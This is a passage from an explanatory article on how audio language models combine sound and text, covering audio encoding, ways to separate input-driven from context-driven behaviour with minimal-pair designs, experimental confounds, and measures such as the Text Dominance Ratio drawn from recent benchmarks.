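# Separating input-driven from context-driven behaviour in audio language models

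## How audio language models combine sound and text

An audio language model takes both sound and text as input and answers in text or speech. Developers build these models to answer questions about recordings, take notes on meetings and hold spoken conversations. Because the model receives the recording and the written prompt together, its answers are hard to interpret. *Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which a recording contains an alarm, the accompanying text claims that no alarm went off, and the model answers "no alarm". The model may have failed to detect the alarm, or it may have detected it and followed the text anyway, and the answer would be the same. Researchers use the term "text dominance" for the tendency to follow text when it contradicts the sound.

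A correct answer does not show that a model used the audio. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the questions from three benchmarks without any audio, and the models kept 60–72% of the scores they got with it. Finding out whether a model used a sound requires knowing what happens to that sound between the recording and the answer.

### From waveform to answer

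Most of the models whose internals researchers have studied are speech-aware text language models, the term used in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Each is a text model with a front end that turns sound into vectors the text model can process.

Suppose Qwen3.5-Omni receives a 23-second recording of the alarm. Its front end, described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), first resamples the waveform to 16,000 values per second, which gives 368,000 numbers. It then measures the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window and repeats the measurement every 10 milliseconds. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time, with about 2,300 columns. A neural network called the audio encoder shortens this sixteenfold to about 144 vectors, one for every 160 milliseconds of sound.

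Any information the encoder drops is lost to the rest of the model, and what the encoder keeps depends on its training. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the encoder of the earlier Qwen3-Omni was trained on 20 million hours of audio, of which 90% was speech recognition data and 10% was for broader audio understanding. This mix suggests that the encoder may preserve words better than alarms, but it is only weak evidence.

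Next comes a projector, also called an adapter, which converts the encoder's vectors to the width of the text model's own token vectors. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) names two popular designs. One is a small feed-forward network that resizes the vectors. The other, a Q-Former, has a fixed set of learned queries that collect information from the encoder's output. Either way, the converted vectors, or audio tokens, go into the same sequence as the tokens of the written prompt. The text model processes the whole sequence and predicts the next token. *Qwen-Audio* (2023) writes the prediction as

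$$P_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\ \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)\big),$$

the probability of text token $x_t$ given all the text before it and the encoded audio $a$. Nothing in the formula fixes how much either source counts. Training settles that, and the text model has often had a long education in text alone before it meets any sound: *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026), for instance, starts from the text-only Qwen-2.5-7B.

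Some models depart from this layout. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) keeps the audio out of the token sequence and inserts cross-attention layers before each block of the language model, so that the text positions can draw on the audio features. A learned gate scales the contribution of these layers. Other models turn speech into discrete tokens from a fixed codebook, much as a text model splits writing into word pieces. SpiritLM, which Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, handles speech and text tokens in one stream, with markers where the kind of token changes. According to *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), continuous vectors keep more of the tone of voice, while discrete tokens lose some fine acoustic detail.

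Published descriptions sometimes disagree about a model's layout. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes Qwen2-Audio as a cross-attention model, while *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026) describes audio tokens inside the model's main sequence. The second paper's measurements of attention to those tokens depend on its description being correct.

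### Inside the transformer

The text model is a transformer, a stack of layers that repeatedly update one vector per token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Write $h_{\ell,i}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \sum_k o_{\ell,k,i} + m_{\ell,i},$$

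where $o_{\ell,k,i}$ is the contribution of attention head $k$ and $m_{\ell,i}$ that of the layer's feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position $i$, it computes a weight $A_{\ell,k}[i,j]$ for every position $j$ it can attend to. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is a weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions. A head's attention mass on a set of tokens, such as the audio tokens, is the total weight it gives them. Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox v0.6, two open-weight models used repeatedly in this research, each have 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of 32 layers.

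The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, back to the stream. A neuron can therefore respond to the alarm at a text position only after a head has moved information about the alarm to that position. A component is a head, a neuron or any other part of the model that researchers can measure or alter separately.

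Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the order of the inputs matters. If the recording comes first, the vectors at the audio positions are the same whatever text follows, and the model can combine the alarm with the denial only at later positions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this property in their study of Qwen3-Omni, *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* The answer options come after the audio in the prompt, so what they decode at the audio positions cannot have leaked from those options.

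The last position of the prompt is the answer position. From its final vector the model computes the first token of the answer:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{L,n}), \qquad P(v) = \mathrm{softmax}(z)_v.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $n$ is the answer position, and $W_U$ is a matrix that gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is more likely than "no" when the logit difference $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ is positive. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) found that sound had its strongest effect on the answer at position $n$ in all the models they tested, which came from the DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral families.

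### Three sources of an answer

In a variant of the alarm recording, someone calls out "it's only a drill", sounding frightened. The prompt contains a written incident log and a question about whether there is an emergency. The model could base its answer on the alarm tone and the fear in the voice, on the spoken words, or on the log.

An ordinary transcript would keep the spoken words, which are the lexical content of the recording. It would lose the fear, which is paralinguistic information (what a voice conveys beyond its words), and the alarm, which is environmental sound. The textual context includes the log, the question, any text the model has already generated, and the expectations it forms from all of these.

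Lexical content is the awkward case, because it arrives as sound but carries what text carries. Billa puts the distinction into a formula. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The acoustic surplus of a task is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y).$$

Sound adds almost nothing to the words if the question is what a news item is about. It should add more if the question is whether the speaker was being sarcastic. In some test recordings, the words don't help at all. For example, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", which actors speak in different emotional tones.

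When a transcript suffices for a task, a model that processes sound directly may behave like a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model reads it. Billa tested this by pairing the recogniser Whisper with the same text model that each audio model contains. On four-way classification of news items, Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Ultravox must have used the recording, since the news item appeared nowhere else, but it need not have used anything beyond the spoken words. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on the tasks where a transcript suffices.

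Evidence from inside the models also suggests that they turn speech into something like text. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models with discrete speech tokens. They applied each model's own output step to its intermediate vectors, a technique called the logit lens. In a model built on Llama 3.2 3B, the written form of the spoken word appeared among the top ten candidates in at least one layer for about 62% of words, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. This criterion is generous, but other words of similar frequency met it far less often.

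Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, picked a hundred attention heads by their behaviour in a text-only model as it described what one of six written passages was about. Das then forced the heads with the same indices in an audio model to attend to one of six speakers. Qwen2-Audio described the target speaker in 95.0% of trials, Ultravox in 85.0% and SALMONN in 80.8%.

The match between speech and text is far from complete. Modica and colleagues traced SpiritLM's recall of a fact to particular positions and layers when the prompt was written, but the trace was much weaker and more diffuse when the prompt was spoken.

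"The model uses the audio" can therefore mean that it picked up the alarm, the fear in the voice, or only the words, so a test has to specify which of these is meant.

### Input-driven and context-driven responses

Suppose an audio language model receives acoustic signal $a$ with textual context $c$, and let $r(a,c)$ be any quantity one can then measure, such as the probability of an answer, the output of a head, or the activation of a neuron. The quantity is input-driven if it changes when $a$ changes and $c$ stays fixed, and context-driven if it changes when $c$ changes and $a$ stays fixed. Fan and colleagues change $a$ by swapping the recording for another clip or for silence while keeping the written question and options identical. Gao and colleagues change $c$ by deleting only the sentence that contradicts the recording, while keeping the recording itself.

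The labels can overlap. The table shows the activations of four imaginary neurons under every combination of two sounds and two prompts. The "denial" is a sentence claiming that no alarm went off.

| Neuron | Alarm, no denial | Alarm, denial | Silence, no denial | Silence, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-driven only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-driven only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, separately | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
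| Only the combination | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in the bottom row responds only when an alarm and a denial occur together, as a detector of contradictions would. An experimenter who swaps alarm for silence without the denial in the prompt sees no change and concludes that the sound is irrelevant to this neuron. With the denial in place, the same swap switches it off. It takes all four cells to catch such a case, and a single number summarises them:

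$$r(a,c) - r(a',c) - r(a,c') + r(a',c').$$

If $a$ is the alarm, $a'$ is silence, $c$ is the denial and $c'$ is its absence, this interaction is 1 for the bottom row and 0 for the others.

Almost every activation in a network shifts slightly when any part of the input changes, so a useful test for input-driven behaviour needs a threshold or a comparison with an irrelevant change. A neuron can pass such a test without being sensitive to tone or environmental sound. If two recordings differ in a spoken word, a neuron that tracks the word's meaning will pass, even if it would respond identically to the word in print.

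### Why a model may ignore a sound

A model may answer "no alarm" to a recording of a ringing alarm for three broad reasons. The front end may not have encoded the sound, producing much the same vectors as it would have without an alarm. The sound may have been encoded in the residual stream, but no later component carried that information to the answer. Or the model may have used the information, making "yes" more likely, but the text outweighed it with a stronger effect towards "no".

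We can't tell from a single run whether the model failed to encode the alarm, encoded it but didn't use it, or used it but gave more weight to the denial, even if we know the exact probabilities of "yes" and "no". As a hypothetical example, suppose the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is 0 without any evidence. If the model didn't encode the alarm or didn't use it, the alarm contributes 0 and the denial might contribute −3, for a total of −3. If the model used the alarm, the alarm might contribute +2 and the denial −5, which also gives −3.

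Deleting the denial helps show whether the alarm had been outweighed, because the difference then becomes +2 if it had and 0 otherwise. But comparing outputs on this question cannot show whether the alarm was never encoded or was encoded but not used, because the alarm does not affect the output in either case. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the model's internals.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the effects of the two sources add up, and they may not. The denial might stop the model from retrieving the alarm. In that case, the run without the denial shows what the model can do with the sound, but the model reached its answer differently in the run with the denial. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility about their own comparison and therefore examine internal states. They point out that the distinction matters in practice, because a model that fails to perceive the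 sound needs better acoustic encoding, while one that perceives it but follows the text needs a better way of resolving conflicts.

Chen, Huang and Lee divide methods for studying a model's internals into observational ones, which record internal states without altering them, and interventional ones, which change a state during the run and measure the effect on the answer. A typical observational method is the probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the residual stream whether, for example, a clip contained an alarm. If the probe succeeds on new clips, and the clips with alarms do not differ from those without in some other way, such as loudness, then the residual stream encoded the alarm. As Fan and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily mean that later parts of the model used that information.

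In Ultravox, a large attention weight did not guarantee influence over the answer. Das took the hundred heads that attended most to the segment the question asked about and forced their attention towards a chosen speaker. The model then described that speaker in only 1.7% of trials. With the hundred heads whose attention shifted most with the question, it did so in 99.0%. This was the most extreme of six comparisons, and the two sets of heads lay about seventeen layers apart, so depth may explain part of the gap.

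Interventions test that influence directly. Researchers can remove a component's contribution (ablation) or copy a state from one run into another (activation patching). If the answer changes, the altered state affected it, at least for those inputs. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another component may supply the same information.

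## Designing inputs that differ only in sound or only in text

Measuring a model's answers and intervening on its internal states both require inputs that differ in one known respect. Two such inputs are called a minimal pair, a term from linguistics for words like *beg* and *bag*, which differ only in the vowel. A minimal pair shows the effect of one change in one setting, so finding out how sound and text interact takes at least four inputs.

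### Two sounds crossed with two texts

Suppose a speaker records the sentence "I'm on the third floor" twice, sounding frightened the first time and calm the second. An experimenter writes two notes of similar length to go with the recordings. One reads "The call came in on Tuesday", which has no bearing on the caller's mood, and the other reads "The caller sounds very calm". Every prompt ends with the same question, whether the speaker sounds frightened, and the experimenter records the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". With invented numbers, the four runs might look like this:

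| | Neutral note | Note about calm |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened voice | +2 | −1 |
| Calm voice | −2 | −3 |

Changing the voice from frightened to calm lowers the score by 4 with the neutral note, but by only 2 with the note about calm. Replacing the neutral note with the note about calm lowers the score by 3 for the frightened voice and by 1 for the calm one. The score differs by 5 between the frightened voice with the neutral note and the calm voice with the note about calm, but because both voice and note changed, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to each.

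In the right-hand column, the voice changes the score by 2, but the model answers "no" both times, so comparing only the answers would miss the effect.

All four runs are needed, because the interaction defined earlier can't be calculated from any three of them. Without the bottom-right cell, the voice appears to have an effect of 4 and the note an effect of −3. If the two effects simply added up, the missing score would be −5. The actual score is −3 because the note also weakened the effect of the voice, and the interaction is −2.

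The experimenter also has to choose a scale in advance. If the missing score really had been −5, there would be no interaction in the logits. But on the scale of the probability of "yes" (counting only the two answers), the voice would make a difference of 76 percentage points with the neutral note and 26 with the other. This apparent interaction arises only because softmax compresses differences between scores when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

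The closest published design is *DEAF*, a benchmark by Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026). It uses clips in which the spoken words agree or disagree with the voice or background sound, and presents them with or without a misleading written sentence while keeping the question the same. On emotion, Qwen3-Omni was right 6.0% of the time when only the spoken words were misleading, 25.9% when only the written sentence was, and 0.1% when both were. However, the text changes along with the sound, because the misleading sentence echoes the spoken words in one condition and contradicts the recording in the other. The paper also describes the clips used when only the written sentence is misleading inconsistently, as matched in one place and neutral in content in another. If they are matched, the spoken words also point to the right answer, so a correct response need not have come from the voice.

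### Changing the sound

Every way of changing the sound disturbs something besides the intended target.

| Change | What stays fixed | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Silence of equal length | Written text, number of audio tokens | Everything in the recording, including its words |
| Noise | Written text, length | Words and voice together, more so as the noise gets louder |
| Another recording | Written text | Speaker, background and usually words and length |
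| Same sentence and speaker, another tone | Words, speaker | Pitch, loudness and timing all at once |
| Digital edit of one cue | Words, speaker, the particular performance | Neighbouring cues; the editing may leave artefacts |
| Synthetic reading of the transcript | Words | Voice, delivery, background, naturalness |

Replacing a clip with silence removes the sound, but the silence can itself change a model's answers. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added five seconds of silence, noise or unrelated sound to written questions that need no audio. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence, but adding silence switched 10.2% of its answers between right and wrong, in equal numbers each way. Noise switched 9.6%. Random sampling does not explain this, because the model always picked its most likely next token.

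The effect grew with the length of the silence, so a silent clip should last as long as the recording it replaces. This also keeps the number of audio tokens the same. The rate at which answers change under irrelevant sound is also a useful baseline. If swapping one meaningful recording for another changes a tenth of a model's answers, silence may change at least as many.

Silence, noise and removing the audio all share a larger problem, which is that they take away the words too. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, wanted a comparison that keeps them. They posed each question with five different inputs: the question alone, a transcript made by the recogniser Whisper, a synthetic reading of that transcript, the original recording, and the transcript together with the recording. They then calculated two gains in accuracy:

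$$S = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{recording}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{synthetic reading}),$$

$$H = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{transcript and recording}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{transcript}).$$

Across 19 open models, both gains, $S$ and $H$, were close to zero on tasks where the words usually suffice. On tasks about the recording as a whole, such as emotion or speaker identity, $S$ averaged 9.8 percentage points and $H$ 8.0. On tasks about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, they averaged 3.1 and 2.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 26.4 and 22.6 points on these same tasks, so they do contain usable sound.

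The gain $S$ may partly measure how well a model handles synthetic speech, and the gain $H$ may partly measure how a written transcript changes how the model processes the audio. Neither flaw affects the other gain, so it is reassuring that the two agree. But both depend on the same Whisper transcript. If Whisper misses a word, the original recording still contains it, so both gains rise for a reason unrelated to tone of voice.

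Recording the same speaker saying the same sentence in two tones avoids most of these problems. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) uses such pairs from three speech collections, contrasting questions with statements and one emotion with another. The two recordings still differ in pitch, loudness and timing all at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

A difference in sound can be too subtle even for people. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of English words such as *permit*, which speakers stress differently as a noun and as a verb. Listeners heard both versions and then a third recording from another speaker, and chose which version it resembled. Native English listeners got 29% wrong, compared with 9% for Japanese listeners on pitch accent and 2% for Mandarin listeners on tone. A model that fails on English stress is therefore failing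 on a contrast that native listeners also often get wrong. In 4 of the 15 English pairs, a vowel changes along with the stress, and both people and speech encoders did best on pairs of this kind, perhaps because of the vowel.

### Pain in the voice

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) combines natural pairs with digital editing. Its recordings come from an existing dataset in which volunteers put a hand in painfully cold water, or in warm water as a control. The volunteers read sentences unrelated to pain and also said their pain rating aloud. Li and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or more out of 10 as pain and asked seven models whether each speaker was in pain.

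On the neutral sentences, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on pain clips and on no-pain clips) was between 48.1% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. On the spoken ratings, it was between 89.1% and 99.7%. These two kinds of recording differ in much more than their words, so the study also had the models compare two clips of the same person reading the same sentence, one with pain and one without. The models did no better, at 40.9% to 52.4%. OpenAI's gpt-realtime chose the second clip in all 208 trials, which gave it exactly 50% because every pair appeared in both orders.

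The same model also shows why a change in answers is weak evidence of listening. gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 6.3% of the no-pain items when it received the neutral sentences as text, and for 85.0% when it received the recordings. Its answers changed greatly with the audio, even though the speaker's pain had almost no effect on them.

A conventional classifier trained on 88 acoustic measurements reached 65.7% on the pain task, so the recordings carry some signal of pain, though not a strong one. Without that signal, chance scores would mean little. The study gives no human score on the task, so it is hard to say how well a good listener should do.

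To test whether the models could detect the relevant cues at all, Li and colleagues took 100 neutral recordings and made two extreme versions of each, changing one cue in opposite directions. They shifted pitch by eight semitones down or up, loudness by 20 decibels, and the strength of the higher frequencies (the spectral tilt) by 15 decibels. For the other two cues, they flattened or exaggerated the variation in pitch or loudness over time. Three listeners judged 20 pairs per cue and were right 98.7% of the time. The researchers had dropped a sixth cue, voice quality, after it failed a pilot listening check. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which listeners and five of the models picked the clip that was higher on the cue.

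| | Pitch | Loudness | Spectral tilt | Pitch variation | Loudness variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 96 | 93 | 87 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 90 | 91 | 72 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83 | 95 | 91 | 51 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| gpt-realtime | 57 | 54 | 56 | 52 | 42 |

Failing to detect the cues could explain the pain results of the two weakest models here, but not those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On loudness variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored 38% and 36%, reliably below chance, which suggests that they detected a difference and labelled it the wrong way round.

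Editing one cue in a recording can change others. For their extreme edits, Li and colleagues matched each clip's overall level to the original recording, except when loudness was the cue, but did not control other side effects. They measured these side effects in a separate experiment with gentler edits. Raising the volume by one decibel changed loudness by 0.71 standard deviations and a measure of how fast the spectrum changes by 1.23. Lengthening the pauses changed pause length by 0.77 standard deviations and an unrelated spectral measure by 4.12. They also ran recordings through the editing software with the edit set to zero to isolate the effect of the processing itself. With that control, they found that an apparent effect of speech rate on a pain classifier was an artefact.

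### Same transcript or different transcripts

Both clips can also go into one prompt for the model to compare. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,175 such pairs to test models as judges of generated speech. The model has to choose the clip that better fits an instruction about style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender. The two clips have the same transcript in 47.0% of pairs. In the emphasis pairs, both sentences contain the word to be emphasised, even when the rest differs.

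In 2,415 of the pairs, the right answer is a tie. For style, age and gender, both clips fit the instruction in half of the ties and fail it in the other half. For emphasis, both clips in a tie always fail, because the researchers could not verify that two speakers had stressed a word identically. Speaking rate has no ties.

Six human raters averaged 79.2% on a subset. Among the models, all from 2024 or 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 61.5%, and the others scored between 33.8% and 50.2%. The models had the most trouble with ties. On emphasis, Gemini was right on 82.3% of the pairs that had a winner but only 19.3% of the ties. On style, GPT-4o Audio was right on 69.0% of the pairs that had a winner and 3.8% of the ties. A test without ties would have missed this weakness, because a model that never answers "tie" can look competent when every pair has a winner.

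On style, Gemini scored 83.8% when the transcripts matched and 36.6% when they differed, while people scored about 86% and 85%. Jeon and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the words when judging style. That may be true, but Gemini's weakness on ties could also explain the gap. The published scores imply that ties make up at most about 38% of the same-transcript style pairs and at least 54% of the different-transcript ones. If the same-transcript pairs include no ties, which the scores permit, this weakness would predict a score of about 38% when transcripts differ, close to Gemini's actual 36.6%. The benchmark balances transcripts overall, but the style comparison would need the same share of ties in both groups.

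For emphasis, the pattern reversed, and Gemini scored lower with matching transcripts (43.5%) than with different ones (56.4%). The researchers suggest that a different surrounding sentence adds clues from rhythm and intonation. If so, pairs with matching transcripts are the stricter test of whether a model can detect stress on a single word.

### Changing the text

With the recording fixed, an experimenter can remove a written claim, reverse it, replace it with something neutral, or ask a different question.

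Removing "The caller sounds very calm" is the simplest option, but it also shortens the prompt, moves everything after it to earlier positions, and removes any mention of the caller's mood. Reversing the claim to "The caller sounds very frightened" keeps the length and the topic, but the difference in score then combines two opposite effects. If the score is −1 with the claim of calm and +2.5 with the claim of fear, the difference is 3.5, and separating the two effects requires a neutral note. The neutral note in the example above scores +2, so the claim of calm accounts for 3 of the 3.5 points. A neutral replacement is therefore usually the best reference, but no sentence is guaranteed to be neutral for a model, so it is safer to use several.

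*Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports a test of 27 questions, each rewritten to name an emotion that contradicted the one in the recording, such as "happy" in place of a negative emotion. The model's answer stayed consistent with the recording in 17 cases. With so few questions, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 78%. Rewriting a question also changes what it asks, which a separate note would avoid.

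An experimenter can also keep the recording the same and change the question. "Does the speaker sound frightened?" and "Which floor is the speaker on?" require different information from the same sound. The answers use different words, so their logits are not comparable, but the experimenter can still compare attention or other internal activity between the two runs. A second question can also show whether a model that misjudged the voice understood the words. Xiong and colleagues checked this by asking what the speaker was talking about.

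### Minimal pairs that test grammar

Some studies of speech models use minimal pairs to answer a different question. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". The researchers turned 116,300 written pairs, covering 67 grammatical tasks and 4 about the meaning of concepts, into synthetic speech. They passed the speech through 16 encoders and trained a simple classifier on each layer to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

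Encoders trained only on audio scored above 90% on syntax and 80–90% on word forms, but only about 60% on concepts, such as whether one boils things with a kettle or a hammer. Chance is 50%. So these encoders learn a good deal of grammar without any text.

The two sentences in each pair differ in a word, so a system that converted speech to text perfectly and discarded the voice could get every pair right. The test therefore does not measure reliance on sound that a transcript would lose, such as fear in a voice or an alarm. It also has no competing written prompt, and the classifier shows only that information is present in the encoder. He and colleagues acknowledge that their set has no pairs differing in stress, intonation or vowel length.

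Spoken versions of written pairs can also fail because some grammatical contrasts are silent. For example, the French verb forms *aurais* and *aurait* are spelled differently but sound identical. *GSLM2* (2026) describes a filter in which a text model flags pairs whose contrast listeners could not hear, and native speakers check a sample of 50 per language.

### Confounds and remedies

Synthetic voices make it easy to hold the words constant, but results from them may not apply to human speech. Sun and colleagues compared how well each layer of a speech encoder separated their pairs in natural and in synthetic speech. The typical correlation between the two across layers was 0.93 for Japanese and Mandarin. For English stress it was 0.50 with one synthesiser and 0.85 with another, so the choice of synthesiser alone could change which layer looks best.

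Listening checks help if people do them. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, built 183 phone-call scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes, and so does the right action. In one, a caller offers to pay forty dollars towards a debt, and if the caller is sobbing, the agent should offer a hardship review instead of taking the payment. Listeners picked the intended cue in 78% of judgments, against 26% by chance. However, most clips were checked only by a Gemini model, which agreed with people on just a third of the 61 clips that both rated. Mangla also recorded 49 variants in a human voice, mostly of deliveries that speech synthesis renders poorly, such as sarcasm.

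**Acted emotion** raises a similar doubt. *MultiVox* (2025) used professional actors to record pairs of queries with the same text but an inverted property of the voice. Actors can repeat a sentence on demand, but they may exaggerate, and a model may recognise an acted emotion but miss the same feeling in an ordinary caller. The pain recordings avoid acting, but their signals are fainter and their labels depend on how each person uses a ten-point scale.

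Another drawback of public recordings of acted emotion is that models may have trained on them. Peng and Nuchged excluded pairs of models and speech collections where they knew the model had trained on the collection.

The **order** of notes, clips and answer options can affect results. A written note can alter the model's vectors at the audio positions only if it comes before the recording. All four inputs should therefore use the same order, and a second set with the order reversed shows whether the result depends on it. When a prompt contains two clips, each pair should appear in both orders. The score of SpeechJudge-7B, one of the models Jeon and colleagues tested, differed by 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct clip came first or second. Lists of possible answers also need shuffling. In Mangla's scenarios, a rule of picking the second action whenever the caller sounded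 unusual would have scored 97.7% before the actions were shuffled.

**Differences in prompt length or wording** can look like effects of content. Two notes should have the same number of tokens under the model's own tokeniser, which equal word counts do not ensure. Peng and Nuchged asked each question in several paraphrases and took the majority answer to guard against odd reactions to a single phrasing.

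**Transcripts that reveal the label** are the most damaging confound, because they let a model succeed without using the voice. For example, "I am so happy" nearly gives away the answer to a question about the speaker's emotion. Chen and colleagues address this by using neutral sentences and wordless sounds. An easier check is to run every item as text alone. On the spoken pain ratings, each of the six models that accept text without audio scored at least 98.7% this way, which shows that the transcripts revealed the labels.

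Mangla extends this check into a comparison with a system that never receives the sound. Each model acts once on the recording and once on the exact transcript, and so does a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model chooses the action. The model passes only if hearing the call improves its actions by more than it improves the pipeline's:

$$(\text{audio} - \text{transcript})_{\text{model}} - (\text{audio} - \text{transcript})_{\text{pipeline}} > 0.$$

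Subtracting the pipeline's change accounts for words that the recogniser drops or mishears. This assumes that a model that ignored the voice would lose or gain as much as the pipeline does when the input changes from transcript to audio. Of the 23 systems that could take this test in September 2026, 11 passed.

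## Measuring how far answers follow the sound

The simplest way to use these paired inputs is to compare the model's answers. This requires no access to internal states, so it works on closed systems such as Gemini and GPT as well as on open-weight models. When the recording and the text conflict, the answer shows which one the model followed, but explaining why requires further controls.

### The Text Dominance Ratio

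Suppose a recording and a written transcript disagree about one detail. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, defines the Text Dominance Ratio (TDR) as

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{N_{\text{text}} + N_{\text{audio}}},$$

where $N_{\text{text}}$ is the number of answers that match the transcript and $N_{\text{audio}}$ the number that match the recording. Answers that match neither drop out. If a model follows the text on 30 of 100 conflicts, follows the recording on 60 and gives 10 unusable answers, its TDR is 30/90, or 33%.

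Dropping unusable answers can make a large difference when they are common. In a test by Xiong and colleagues where the spoken words conflicted with the tone of voice, GPT-4o-Audio followed the words in 64.7% of its answers, the voice in 1.0%, and neither in 34.3%. They report the 64.7% as a "Text Dominance Score", but the TDR for the same answers would be 98.5% because it leaves out those that followed neither.

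If the prompt tells the model to go by the recording, the ideal TDR is 0. Without such an instruction there is no obvious ideal, and *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) uses an even split (50%) as its reference. Random guessing between two options also gives 50%.

### Conflicts over a single detail

Billa's benchmark, ALME, pairs short clips of natural speech with transcripts that have one wrong detail. In one item, the speaker mentions "his three daughters", the transcript has "his two daughters", and the model must choose between "three" and "two". ALME contains 57,602 such conflicts, involving numbers, adjectives, times and negation, across English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be incorrect and an instruction to answer from the audio.

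| Model | Accuracy, recording only (%) | Accuracy, transcript only (%) | TDR (%) | TDR that poor hearing could explain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 98.2 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 98.1 | 23.2 | 14.6 |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 48.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 77.9 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 44.2 |

The last column is a rough calculation from Billa's figures, based on the assumption that a model either catches the detail or guesses between the two options. Half of its guesses would be right, so Gemini's error rate of 2.8% on recordings alone implies that it guessed on 5.6% of them. If it followed the transcript whenever it would otherwise have guessed, poor hearing alone would produce a TDR of 5.6%. Each of the four models has a TDR higher than its figure in the last column, so poor hearing of this kind can't fully explain the results. But for every model except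 Gemini, it could account for more than half of the TDR.

The allowance may be too high for Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. They make about as many mistakes with a transcript alone as with a recording alone, so many of their errors probably come from failing to answer the question rather than failing to detect the sound. The allowance may be too low for any model that detects a detail only weakly, and so gets it right when nothing contradicts it but wrong when something does.

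Comparing languages gives better evidence against poor hearing as the explanation, at least for Gemini. Gemini answered correctly from recordings alone 97.7% of the time in English and 96.2% in Chinese, but its TDR was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese.

Billa also tested whether the models fail to discount a suspect transcript. The control replaced the recording with a Whisper transcript, so the model had to choose between two conflicting texts, with the same cues about which was reliable. Gemini's TDR fell from 16.6% to 1.6%, and GPT-4o's from 23.2% to 0.9%. Both models could therefore follow the instruction when both sources were text.

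The control used only the 53,747 items on which Whisper got the key detail right, which makes the text comparison easier, but this can't explain the gap. Even if Gemini had followed the text on all 3,855 excluded items, its TDR on the remaining items would still have been about 11%, and GPT-4o's about 18%.

### Changing the prompt or the model

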